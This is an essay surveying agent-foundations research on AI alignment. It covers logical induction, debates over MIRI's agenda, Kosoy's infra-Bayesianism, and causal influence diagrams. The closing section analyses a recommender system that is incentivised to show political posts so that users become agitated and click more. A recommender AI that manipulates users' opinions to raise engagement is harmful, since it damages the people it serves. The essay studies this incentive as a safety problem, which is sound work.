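You can know what program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output. The input might depend on a coin toss that you did not see, or the program might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, a calculation you have not done. To settle the first question you have to look at the coin, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing your beliefs when you do. You can settle the second just by thinking, but probability theory has no rule for beliefs that change in this way.

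Probability theory rules out uncertainty about provable statements. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, arithmetic guarantees it, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same goes for every theorem, however hard it is to prove. A mathematician who was only 95% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s violated this law.

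The laws of probability require a reasoner to be certain of every logical theorem, as the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1950. The usual defence of these laws, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a person whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can also construct a Dutch book by knowing one logical fact that the customer does not know, so only someone who knows every theorem is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting test but required their reasoner to be safe only from strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable time.

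### Prices and traders

The definition has four parts:

- **A theorem prover** publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- **Prices** between 0 and 1, which a program sets each day for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 stands for a probability of 75%.
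- **Traders** buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a rule for each day that turns the history of prices into a set of orders. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to produce the rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
- **Exploitation** is what the market has to avoid. To see whether a trader exploits the market, value its holdings each day in every "world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

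A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two such sentences is true. A trader who has bought ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what has been proved.

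Traders must also change their orders continuously as prices change. This deals with an old paradox, which arises for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would be doing one or the other at every price, so the market could not settle. A trader whose orders change continuously must pass through some price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

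Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every theorem prover, and gave a program that computes one. The program lists all the efficiently computable traders and makes copies of each with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving the kth trader with a limit of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b), so that the large trader can never lose more than $2. Each day the program searches for prices at which the large trader would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any trader could exploit the market, the large trader would too, since it collects a fixed fraction of that trader's winnings and loses at most $2 on all the others. The prices prevent the large trader from exploiting the market, so no other trader can exploit it either.

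### Remote digits of pi

Suppose the market has to price a series of statements that particular digits of pi are 7s, and the digits are so remote that nobody can compute them yet. The market sets every price at 0.5, perhaps because each statement must be either true or false. These prices look wrong, and the reason follows from the definition.

A trader sells one share in a digit for 50 cents and waits for the prover to settle that digit. If the digit is a 7, the trader pays out $1. It then sells a share in a later digit. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader takes in 50 cents a share and pays out 10 cents on average. After 1,000 settled bets it has made about $400 without predicting any digit. The trader has to wait because, until the prover settles a digit, there is a world in which that digit is a 7. A trader that sold a share every day without waiting could owe more and more in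 some world, so it would not meet the definition of exploitation.

| Price of "this digit is 7" | Profitable trade | Average profit per share | Profit after 1,000 settled bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Sell | 40 cents | $400 |
| 0.20 | Sell | 10 cents | $100 |
| 0.11 | Sell | 1 cent | $10 |
| 0.10 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Buy | 5 cents | $50 |

If the prices stayed above or below 0.1, some trader could keep making money. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices must therefore approach 0.1 if the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless series of them in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If such a method exists, traders can use it and the prices will come to reflect it. Once the prover has computed a particular digit, the price of the statement that it is a 7 goes to 0 or 1.

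### What the theorem guarantees

The same reasoning works for harder patterns. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any one input, but the run might take centuries. A trader can buy "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever its price is low and collect when the run finishes. So for large enough n, the price of the nth statement must be close to 1 by day n, long before the run is over. The separate prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must also eventually add up to nearly 1, even if nobody can tell which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them.

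Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that people have wanted in a reasoner that does not know every theorem. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten follow. For example, the probabilities a logical inductor assigns obey the laws of probability in the limit. It also estimates its own current probabilities accurately and treats its later ones as more reliable than its present ones. The fact that so many properties follow from one definition is good evidence that the definition is natural.

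But nearly all the guarantees are about the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, because the definition ignores mistakes on a finite number of days. No program can compute how long the prices take to converge, either. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any threshold below 1, a day after which the price must stay above the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. The prices of sentences that are not theorems settle below 1. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a threshold that its price fails to stay above after the computed day. One of the searches would always succeed. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can compute those days.

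The longer 2016 paper lists seventeen properties, some of which logical inductors lack. Logical inductors do not use computing power efficiently or work out which questions are worth thinking about for the decision at hand. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account". *Market Logic I*, which develops the idea further, calls it a "somewhat plausible sketch" of reasoning with limited computation.

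Soares did not expect machine learning researchers to use logical induction. He was excited that MIRI could now write down a theory of how, in principle, to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody there could do a few years earlier. This is a fair description of what the paper achieved, but the paper owes a good deal to older mathematics. The betting test comes from Ramsey and de Finetti, and Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had already used prediction markets as a learning algorithm in 2012. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. They invented a setting with a theorem prover, a market and a limited class of traders, in which one can say exactly what is wrong with a price of 0.5.

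### Whether anyone uses complete theories

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, accepted much of the argument from confusion. In 2017 he agreed that AIXI and other existing formalisms were unsatisfying, and said that basic science of this kind had an outstanding record in other fields. But he understood MIRI to be looking for complete sets of axioms for good reasoning, and he could find no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided the problem. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Rice and Manheim, that the closest examples, AIXI and Solomonoff induction, "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems".

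Dewey suggested that one could perhaps describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that the two are so different that the description might reveal nothing about how the network could fail. Any practical system would also have to approximate the axioms, and might lose the properties that made them attractive. In logical induction, for example, a designer can make the market faster by admitting only traders that do less computing, but its guarantees are then weaker and still apply only in the long run.

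Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Bayes, Claude Shannon and Judea Pearl were better examples of useful basic theory. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian reasoning to justify their methods, and he hoped a good account of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful. He also illustrated the danger of weak foundations with a decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The decision seemed minor but was still causing security holes decades later.

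The 2018 update adds interval arithmetic as an example of a theory that makes a system safer without making it more powerful. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it returns the bounds 1.97 and 2.03. This is no faster than ordinary arithmetic, but the user knows how large the error can be.

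Soares's examples, Bayes' theorem and Pearl's causal models, show that basic theory can be useful to engineers, which Dewey had not denied. Each describes one part of reasoning, not a complete AI system, and both are the kind of established mathematics that people who adapt formalisms already use. The examples therefore support looking for new partial theories. Dewey had asked for a case where a complete theory helped with a real system, and Soares's reply does not give one.

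Another objection is that the embedded agency agenda needs new breakthroughs on long-standing conceptual puzzles before it can make any risk easier to manage. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the agenda "highly speculative" for this reason. The paper instead describes a safety layer for an AI agent in established notation and relates it to known engineering methods. Soares would partly agree with the objection, since he called MIRI's new work "blue sky" research. But if he is right that the existing concepts cannot express the problem, work that starts from them is speculative too.

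### Neat models and confirmation bias

In an online discussion, Chris Leong argued that when people stumble on a mathematical model, they easily fall into confirmation bias and stop asking whether what they are doing makes sense from first principles. Leong feared that this was happening in agent foundations.

The discussion also includes a defence of such work as "pre-formal". On this view, people can use mathematics to sketch a problem, as physicists and economists often do, just as others use words. Leong accepted that this was possible. The worry remains, though, because a rough idea looks more finished in equations than in words, even to the person who had it.

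Logical induction has a better defence, because most of the properties on Garrabrant and colleagues' list came from other people, some writing half a century earlier, so the inventors did not choose their own test. They also reported which properties their method lacked. Few new formalisms can be judged against criteria that already exist. For a concept like "aiming", the people who propose a definition will usually also have to propose the standards for judging it.

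The way MIRI's researchers worked made Leong's worry more serious. Garrabrant told Filan that a year of thinking mostly alone had helped his research, because he had previously made the mistake of averaging his views with those of people around him. In its 2018 update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly so that its researchers could think more freely. Working alone and keeping results private are reasonable ways to protect an unusual idea while it develops, but they protect a mistaken idea equally well.

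### Four different claims

Dewey and Soares were partly arguing about different things. Soares said at the time that he was unsure whether they disagreed or had misunderstood each other. Rice and Manheim later sorted the arguments for MIRI's programme into four, which often sound alike:

| Rationale | What the research is supposed to achieve | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | It helps with some safety questions, whether or not other work would help more | Wei Dai |
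| Deconfusion | People come to understand agency well enough to notice and fix safety problems, even without an exact theory | Soares, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up | Abram Demski, who thinks such a theory is possible |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth |

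A theory used for precise specification need only cover one advanced AI system, which its designers can build to suit the theory, but prediction requires a theory that covers every such system, including those trained by methods nobody understands. Wentworth compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice they can predict little of interest without the higher-level theory.

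Dewey's objection counts against the arguments from precise specification and prediction, since both need an exact theory that applies to real systems. It is much weaker against Soares's argument, which was about deconfusion. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics, including Dewey, seemed to think prediction was MIRI's aim.

Deconfusion also has critics. Richard Ngo argued that research on machine learning, or even on human psychology, can also reduce confusion about minds. Rohin Shah argued that inexact theories are too far removed from actual systems to help align them, and he expected MIRI's theories to remain inexact. The claim that this work has incidental uses is the easiest to defend, but it isn't a reason to do the work first. Even Wei Dai, who made that claim, stopped working on decision theory out of concern that it might speed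 up AI more than it helped safety.

People who argue for the other three rationales generally also believe that alignment is hopeless without this research. Neither the history nor logical induction supports a claim that strong. Archimedes achieved a good deal without formal calculus, and nobody has shown that an AI system must be unsafe because its designers lack a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction did make people less confused about one important concept. An efficient version might become part of a precise specification, but logical induction can't be used to predict what a given neural network will do.

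## The case for generalising known theory where it fails

Vanessa Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, as MIRI did, but she thinks a good part of it already exists. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) starts from AIXI and learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how much data an algorithm needs to learn something. She lists where these theories break down and tries to change only what each failure requires. Factored space models also generalise an existing formalism, causal graphs, but Kosoy has built a whole research programme this way.

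Kosoy compares the theory she wants to cryptography. If a protocol has been proved secure, any remaining danger lies in the proof's assumptions, which fail when, for example, people use their birthdays as passwords. She wants models in which someone can prove that an AI design is aligned, so that others can concentrate on whether the models fit the real system. She also argues that every gap in our understanding of agents matters. If an AI lacks some aspect of intelligence, it is probably too weak to protect people from unaligned AI. If it has that aspect and nobody understands why, it is probably unaligned itself, because alignment is a small target. The second half of this argument assumes that engineers can't align a system they only partly understand by testing and correcting it, which is what most experimental researchers are trying to do.

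### Where the known theories break

AIXI needs unlimited computing power. Some practical algorithms need far less and still have good guarantees, but they assume a world with few states or a very regular structure. A hundred objects with ten possible conditions each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states.

These algorithms also assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent's first press of button A or B is final. In one world, A then gives a reward of 1 at every step and B gives nothing, while in another world the buttons are swapped. Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the reward it would have got if it had known from the start which world it was in. A good learner's regret per step shrinks towards zero. Here, whatever the agent does, its expected regret per step is at least 1/2 in at least one of the worlds. AIXI's hypotheses include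 many worlds with traps like this, so nobody can prove that it has low regret under every hypothesis.

Some facts also take too long to learn even when every mistake is harmless. A terminal that gives a reward for the correct 20-digit binary password is simple to describe, but an agent needs about half a million attempts, on average, to find the password. A guarantee of fast learning must therefore assume more about the world than that it is simple.

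Another problem is that AIXI's reward depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. A designer could tell the agent to maximise its best estimate of that number given its observations. But agents with different sensors would then have goals defined over different things, and it would be unclear what it means for a machine's goals to match a person's.

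Kosoy does not consider expected utility a problem. Its critics often attack one of its axioms or point out that people don't behave as it requires. Kosoy wants them to produce a better alternative, or at least a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one. She trusts expected utility mainly because people have built so much on it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She would judge any theory the same way. She thinks researchers should start from plausible assumptions, build on them, and see whether the result is rich, connects with other bodies of knowledge, explains things and is useful in practice. Each of these qualities is some evidence that they are on the right track.

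This test favours old theories, since a new formalism starts with few connections. A researcher who followed Garrabrant's rule, to look underneath any important concept whose pieces don't fit together, would return to the foundations much sooner. But people other than a theory's inventor can check whether it meets Kosoy's four criteria, and such outside checks are harder when the inventor also sets the standard for success.

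### When every hypothesis is wrong

Kosoy's best-developed work is about nonrealizable problems, in which the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner that assumes it is watching a biased coin and initially treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles near one half, which is wrong but reasonable.

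Now suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 31 tosses the learner has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 67%, just before 32 tails in a row. After 63 tosses it gives tails 66%, just before 64 heads, and it keeps making this error however much data it gets.

An engineer who spotted the pattern could add it to the hypotheses, but an agent in the real world cannot hold an exact description of everything around it. Other agents make this worse. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation finishes. Reflective oracles avoid this, but only if every agent uses the same one.

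One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* objected that a learner may not need to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function gives the size of either the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can ask about a network of ten points that are all connected to each other. The answer is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the learner can identify the function with one question. Kosoy accepted the example but called such cases contrived. She thinks it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a feasibly learnable set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

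Learning theorists usually deal with this problem by setting a lower goal, where the learner only has to do about as well as the best option in some fixed class. This works well for many prediction tasks, but Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning it usually takes an impossible amount of data. Kosoy instead keeps the goal of learning a true hypothesis and allows the hypotheses to be less specific.

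### Sets of distributions and the worst case

In infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second coin toss lands tails, with the other tosses left unspecified. The set contains every distribution that fits, and the hypothesis can be true even if no computer could predict the other tosses. Kosoy said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the idea comes from imprecise probability, which had been used mainly by decision theorists and economists.

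Under the infra-Bayesian rule, an agent that holds such a hypothesis values each option by its worst case in the set, as if an adversary picked the distribution, and takes the option whose worst case is best. Kosoy and Appel call the adversary Murphy.

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 with an unknown chance between 0.3 and 0.9. A Bayesian who considers every chance in that range equally likely values the bet at 0.6 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the worst-case rule, values the bet at only 0.3, and takes the payment. If the true chance is 0.9, the infra-Bayesian's caution gives up 0.4 on average, while the Bayesian gives up at most 0.2 on average by betting.

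Caution is more attractive when something in the environment can exploit the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* describes two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict what an opponent will say, picks one question to ask. The opponent can decline or bet, winning $1.10 for a correct answer and losing $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no effect on the truth, so he values the bet at 5 cents. But Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong unless he would get both right, which happens only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers the worst case over a set that includes every way Omega might choose. Any bet loses money in that case, so she declines.

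An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn to be less cautious. Suppose the agent in the earlier example faces the same choice repeatedly, and one of its hypotheses is that the bet pays at least 80% of the time. If that hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret will eventually earn at least about 0.8 a round. Appel and Kosoy point out that this holds in general, because such a learner does about as well as its most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

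### Why updating needs an extra number

Choosing by the worst case causes trouble when an agent makes a plan and then learns something. This example is from *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by Diffractor (Appel's pen name), with one payoff raised from 0 to 0.1. You see how a fair coin lands, then say "heads" or "tails". The payoffs follow one of two rules, and you have no idea how likely each rule is.

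| | Lands heads, you say "heads" | Lands heads, you say "tails" | Lands tails, you say "heads" | Lands tails, you say "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, you can't do better than to say "tails". If you plan to say "tails" after heads as well, you can expect (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 under rule A and (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 under rule B, so 0.5 at worst. If you plan to say "heads" after heads, you can expect 1 under rule A but only (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 under rule B. The better plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. (You would do better still by choosing at random after heads, but Diffractor considers only agents that do not randomise.)

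Now the coin lands heads. If you update each rule separately, you ignore the payoffs you would have received had it landed tails. Saying "heads" will pay 1 or 0.1, and saying "tails" will pay 0 or 1. The worst cases are 0.1 and 0, so you say "heads" and abandon your plan, even though the plan already allowed for the coin landing heads.

To prevent this, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what each rule would have paid on the branch that did not happen. Tails had a chance of one half and would have paid 1 under rule A and 0.5 under rule B, so the agent adds constants of 0.5 and 0.25. It also keeps the heads branch at its original weight of one half:

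- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 under rule A and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 under rule B.
- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 under rule A and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 under rule B.

The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.5, the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the numbers without changing their order. To be consistent in this way, the agent has to know what it would have done if the coin had landed tails.

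Bayesians can ignore the constant because they have only one distribution, so the constant adds the same amount to every option. With two or more distributions, the constants differ and can change which distribution is the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem if each hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent weighs the hypotheses by probability. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore a generalisation in the strict sense. Kosoy says the update rule is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical language.

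### What the theory has proved

Much of the early work consisted of definitions and their properties. The 2025 papers are about how well agents of this kind can learn. Appel and Kosoy took a theory by Dylan Foster and others for estimating how hard a decision problem is to learn, and extended it to hypotheses that are sets. The central quantity is, roughly, how much a learner can lose if the true hypothesis is one that its choices cannot yet distinguish from its current beliefs. They proved that, if the learner can also estimate well enough, how fast this quantity shrinks determines whether regret can grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1, where T is the number of rounds.

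Their upper and lower bounds on regret are far apart, whereas those in the original theory nearly match. In one case, they prove that some learner's regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), but their lower bound is only about T^(1/2). The theory still improved the best guarantee for a standard kind of reinforcement learning with an adversary, from growth of T^(2/3) to T^(1/2). Over a million episodes, that cuts this factor from 10,000 to 1,000. However, the algorithm would take far too long to run on large problems.

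Their algorithm gets its beliefs from a prediction market. Each hypothesis has its own bettor, which makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market disagrees with it. A pessimistic bettor makes money whenever the market predicts more reward than arrives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so none of them can keep winning, and the market's predictions have to become accurate without becoming too optimistic. Kosoy's programme is meant to generalise established theory, but the idea of using a market came partly from logical induction, which MIRI invented. By her own test, such a link counts in favour of both theories.

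Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, removes probabilities from the hypotheses, which specify only what is possible. For example, physics limits where a car can be a second from now but doesn't determine what the driver will do. A learner watching the car predicts a set of positions each round, and makes a mistake if the car ends up outside the set or if the set includes a position that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proved that, leaving aside logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows as the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. Learning theorists already knew the same three-way split from "apple tasting", in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it, and Kosoy showed how to translate apple-tasting problems into hers.

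All of these results still require the learner's class to contain a true hypothesis, but a hypothesis about what a car can do is much easier to get right than one that also predicts the driver. The theory helps less with Carey's faulty robot, whose beliefs about what people want contained an error, because if every distribution in a set contains the same error, the worst case will contain it too.

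In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak took up the question of computing time, which Appel and Kosoy had left open. For one class of robust bandit problems, they found a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows about as slowly as any learner's can. It keeps a record of the outcomes it has seen evidence for and rates each arm by its worst case, but it discounts bad outcomes more the further they lie from that evidence. It plays the arm with the best rating until the average result is too far from the record, then updates the record and chooses again. A big discrepancy triggers an update after only a few rounds, while a small one takes longer. The algorithm works even if it never discovers everything the adversary could do, because it only needs to know about what the adversary actually does.

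The algorithm works only if the possible outcomes form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak show that if the outcomes form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that researchers don't expect a fast algorithm for it. This case is common, since the ways of dividing probability among a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Choosing the best arm is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which choosing is easy but learning is still hard.

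Aryal and colleagues, who work outside Kosoy and Appel's small laboratory, CORAL, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems that have a few possible outcomes and start afresh each round. In a test where some uncertainty had no known probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than the ordinary agents'. The infra-Bayesian agent optimises for the worst case, so this mainly shows that the method works as intended. The agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind an open box containing $1,000.

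### Matolcsi's criticisms and the replies

David Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics, spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism in a fellowship under Kosoy, and in February 2023 published a long, mostly critical assessment. He found many definitions but very few theorems that were true of infra-Bayesian agents and not of AIXI, though he had expected the formulas to solve much of the problem of embedded agency. The theory did not deal with traps or with AIXI's enormous need for data. Matolcsi thought the output impressive for basically two people and praised the treatment of Newcomb-like problems, but he advised newcomers to try inventing their own theories first. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy agreed that there was not yet strong evidence that the framework would be especially fruitful.

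The papers since then partly answer the complaint about theorems, at least for nonrealizable problems. They don't address the complaint about traps or Matolcsi's deeper doubt about whether real AI systems will resemble ideal agents closely enough for any of this to help. Matolcsi asks whether British generals would have predicted Napoleon's movements better if they had understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. Napoleon had goals and responded to evidence, but he relied on rough heuristics, and Matolcsi expects the first very powerful AI systems to be similar. Kosoy hopes that people will either build AI on principles they understand or learn enough about deep learning to see what ideal it approximates, but neither has happened yet.

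Matolcsi's most serious objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension meant to let an agent care about things it can't observe. In this theory, an agent's values depend on which computations the universe is running, and no computation can have a value below zero. An agent could then see nothing wrong with creating terrible suffering in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy recognises the problem. Her best reply at the time was that if the universe is finite, resources spent on suffering are not available for something good. This did not reassure Matolcsi, and rightly, since the agent would still count a life of torment as no worse than an empty region of space.

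Chris Leong, who worried about neat models and confirmation bias, questioned infra-Bayesianism's success with Newcomb's problem. The original method describes two worlds, one for each prediction, and adds a rule that an agent who proves the prediction wrong gets an infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he always picks the world where the prediction is right. Taking only the closed box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000. Leong argued that the modeller builds in this result by using the infinite reward to rule out the unwanted cases. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory don't need the rule, and that the important question is what an agent can learn. In some repeated games of this sort, ordinary reinforcement learners never reach the best reward, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably does, as long as the outcome does not depend on what the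 agent would do in situations that can never arise. This learning result is a better defence of the theory than the single-round example, which people can solve without any new theory.

### Whether more researchers would help

Nate Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy says this isn't true of her agenda, which she divides into directions that people can pursue in parallel. Her record gives this some support. In 2023 she listed extending the bandit results to reinforcement learning and working out how much computation learning requires. Appel and Kosoy made progress on the first in 2025, and Kosoy and Pathak on the second a year later. But Kosoy co-wrote both papers, so although they show that the problems were ready to work on, they don't show that many people could do so without her.

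The paper on the working agent, which has fifteen authors, is better evidence that outsiders can contribute, although it presents a demonstration and does not extend the theory. Matolcsi's experience suggests otherwise. After three months he did not feel close to understanding the theory in detail, and he reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the original sequence of articles. Diffractor's introduction now has a note directing beginners to a newer explanation.

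Kosoy is probably right about the parts of her agenda she can state in ordinary learning-theory terms. A specialist can read *Ambiguous Online Learning* without knowing infra-Bayesianism, but would need years to learn the vocabulary particular to her agenda before following the work on physicalism. CORAL has been too small to settle the matter. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund for money to hire a third researcher, but the request raised nothing.

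## Causality, studied by both routes

Assistance games, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism address different problems, so it is hard to tell from them whether adapting a formalism or inventing one works better. Causality allows a closer comparison because researchers have tried both, each time starting from Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. Tom Everitt and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, extended Pearl's graphs, while Scott Garrabrant replaced them with a new formalism.

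This is still not a controlled experiment, because Everitt's group wanted to predict what a trained system would try to influence, while Garrabrant wanted to describe agents that reason about themselves. But both needed a model of how an agent's choices affect the world, and anyone can try both formalisms on the same small examples.

### Adding decisions to a causal graph

In Pearl's theory, every variable has a rule that computes its value from the variables that directly affect it and from a random input of its own. A graph shows these direct effects as arrows. To find out what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value, you replace its rule with that value and recalculate everything downstream.

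A causal influence diagram leaves one variable, the decision, without a rule. The agent's policy supplies that rule and turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, to which all of Pearl's definitions apply. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent can see that variable when it chooses. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

The recommender studied by Everitt and colleagues has five variables. The system sees only its own model of the user's opinions, and earns a point for each click:

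- original opinions → model of opinions → posts (the decision)
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions → clicks (the utility)
- posts → clicks

A designer can ask four questions about each variable. One is whether the system would do better if it could see the variable before choosing. If so, the variable has value of information. The designer can test for this by drawing an arrow from the variable to the decision, then checking whether the variable is still connected to the utility while holding fixed the decision and everything else the system sees.

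"Connected" is defined here by a rule called d-separation. Information can pass along a path of arrows in either direction, and fixing a variable in the middle of the path blocks it. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. That path starts out blocked, and fixing the variable, or anything downstream of it, opens the path. For example, if a car will not start, learning that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely, though batteries and fuel are otherwise unrelated. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they must then be statistically independent. The user's original opinions are not d-separated from clicks, because they affect clicks through the later opinions even when the posts and the system's model stay fixed. The system could therefore gain from seeing the original opinions directly.

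A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision. We can test for this by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help, then looking for a path along the remaining arrows from the variable to the decision. The user's original opinions have such a path, through the system's model of them. The designers want the system to respond to these opinions so that it can suit its posts to the user.

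Response incentives can also be unwelcome. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects later grades, but gender affects neither. The arrow from gender to the prediction can therefore be removed, but a path remains from race through the school to the prediction. As a result, every optimal predictor will give some applicants a different prediction than they would have received if their race were different. Hiding the school from the predictor removes this incentive. However, race then has value of information, which it lacked before, so the unfairness will return if the predictor receives any data that reveal race.

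Value of control means that the system could do better if it could set the variable. A variable passes the test if, after the same deletions, a path along the arrows leads from it to the utility. Every variable in the recommender passes, even the original opinions, which the system cannot change. Everitt and colleagues therefore added the instrumental control incentive, which applies only to variables that the system can affect and could gain by affecting. It requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility.

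| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Model of opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Later opinions | Too late to see | No | Possible | Possible |
| Clicks | Too late to see | No | Possible | Possible |

Some numbers show what the last column means. Suppose that political posts agitate the user, that other posts leave the user calm, and that the user clicks at these rates:

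| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 8% | 20% |
| Other post | 10% | 14% |

The system gets a click rate of 20% from political posts and 10% from other posts, so it shows political posts. If the user saw a political post but held the opinions that another post would have left them with, the click rate would fall to 8%. Because this differs from 20%, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The effect on opinions is the only reason to show political posts here, since without it they would get fewer clicks than other posts.

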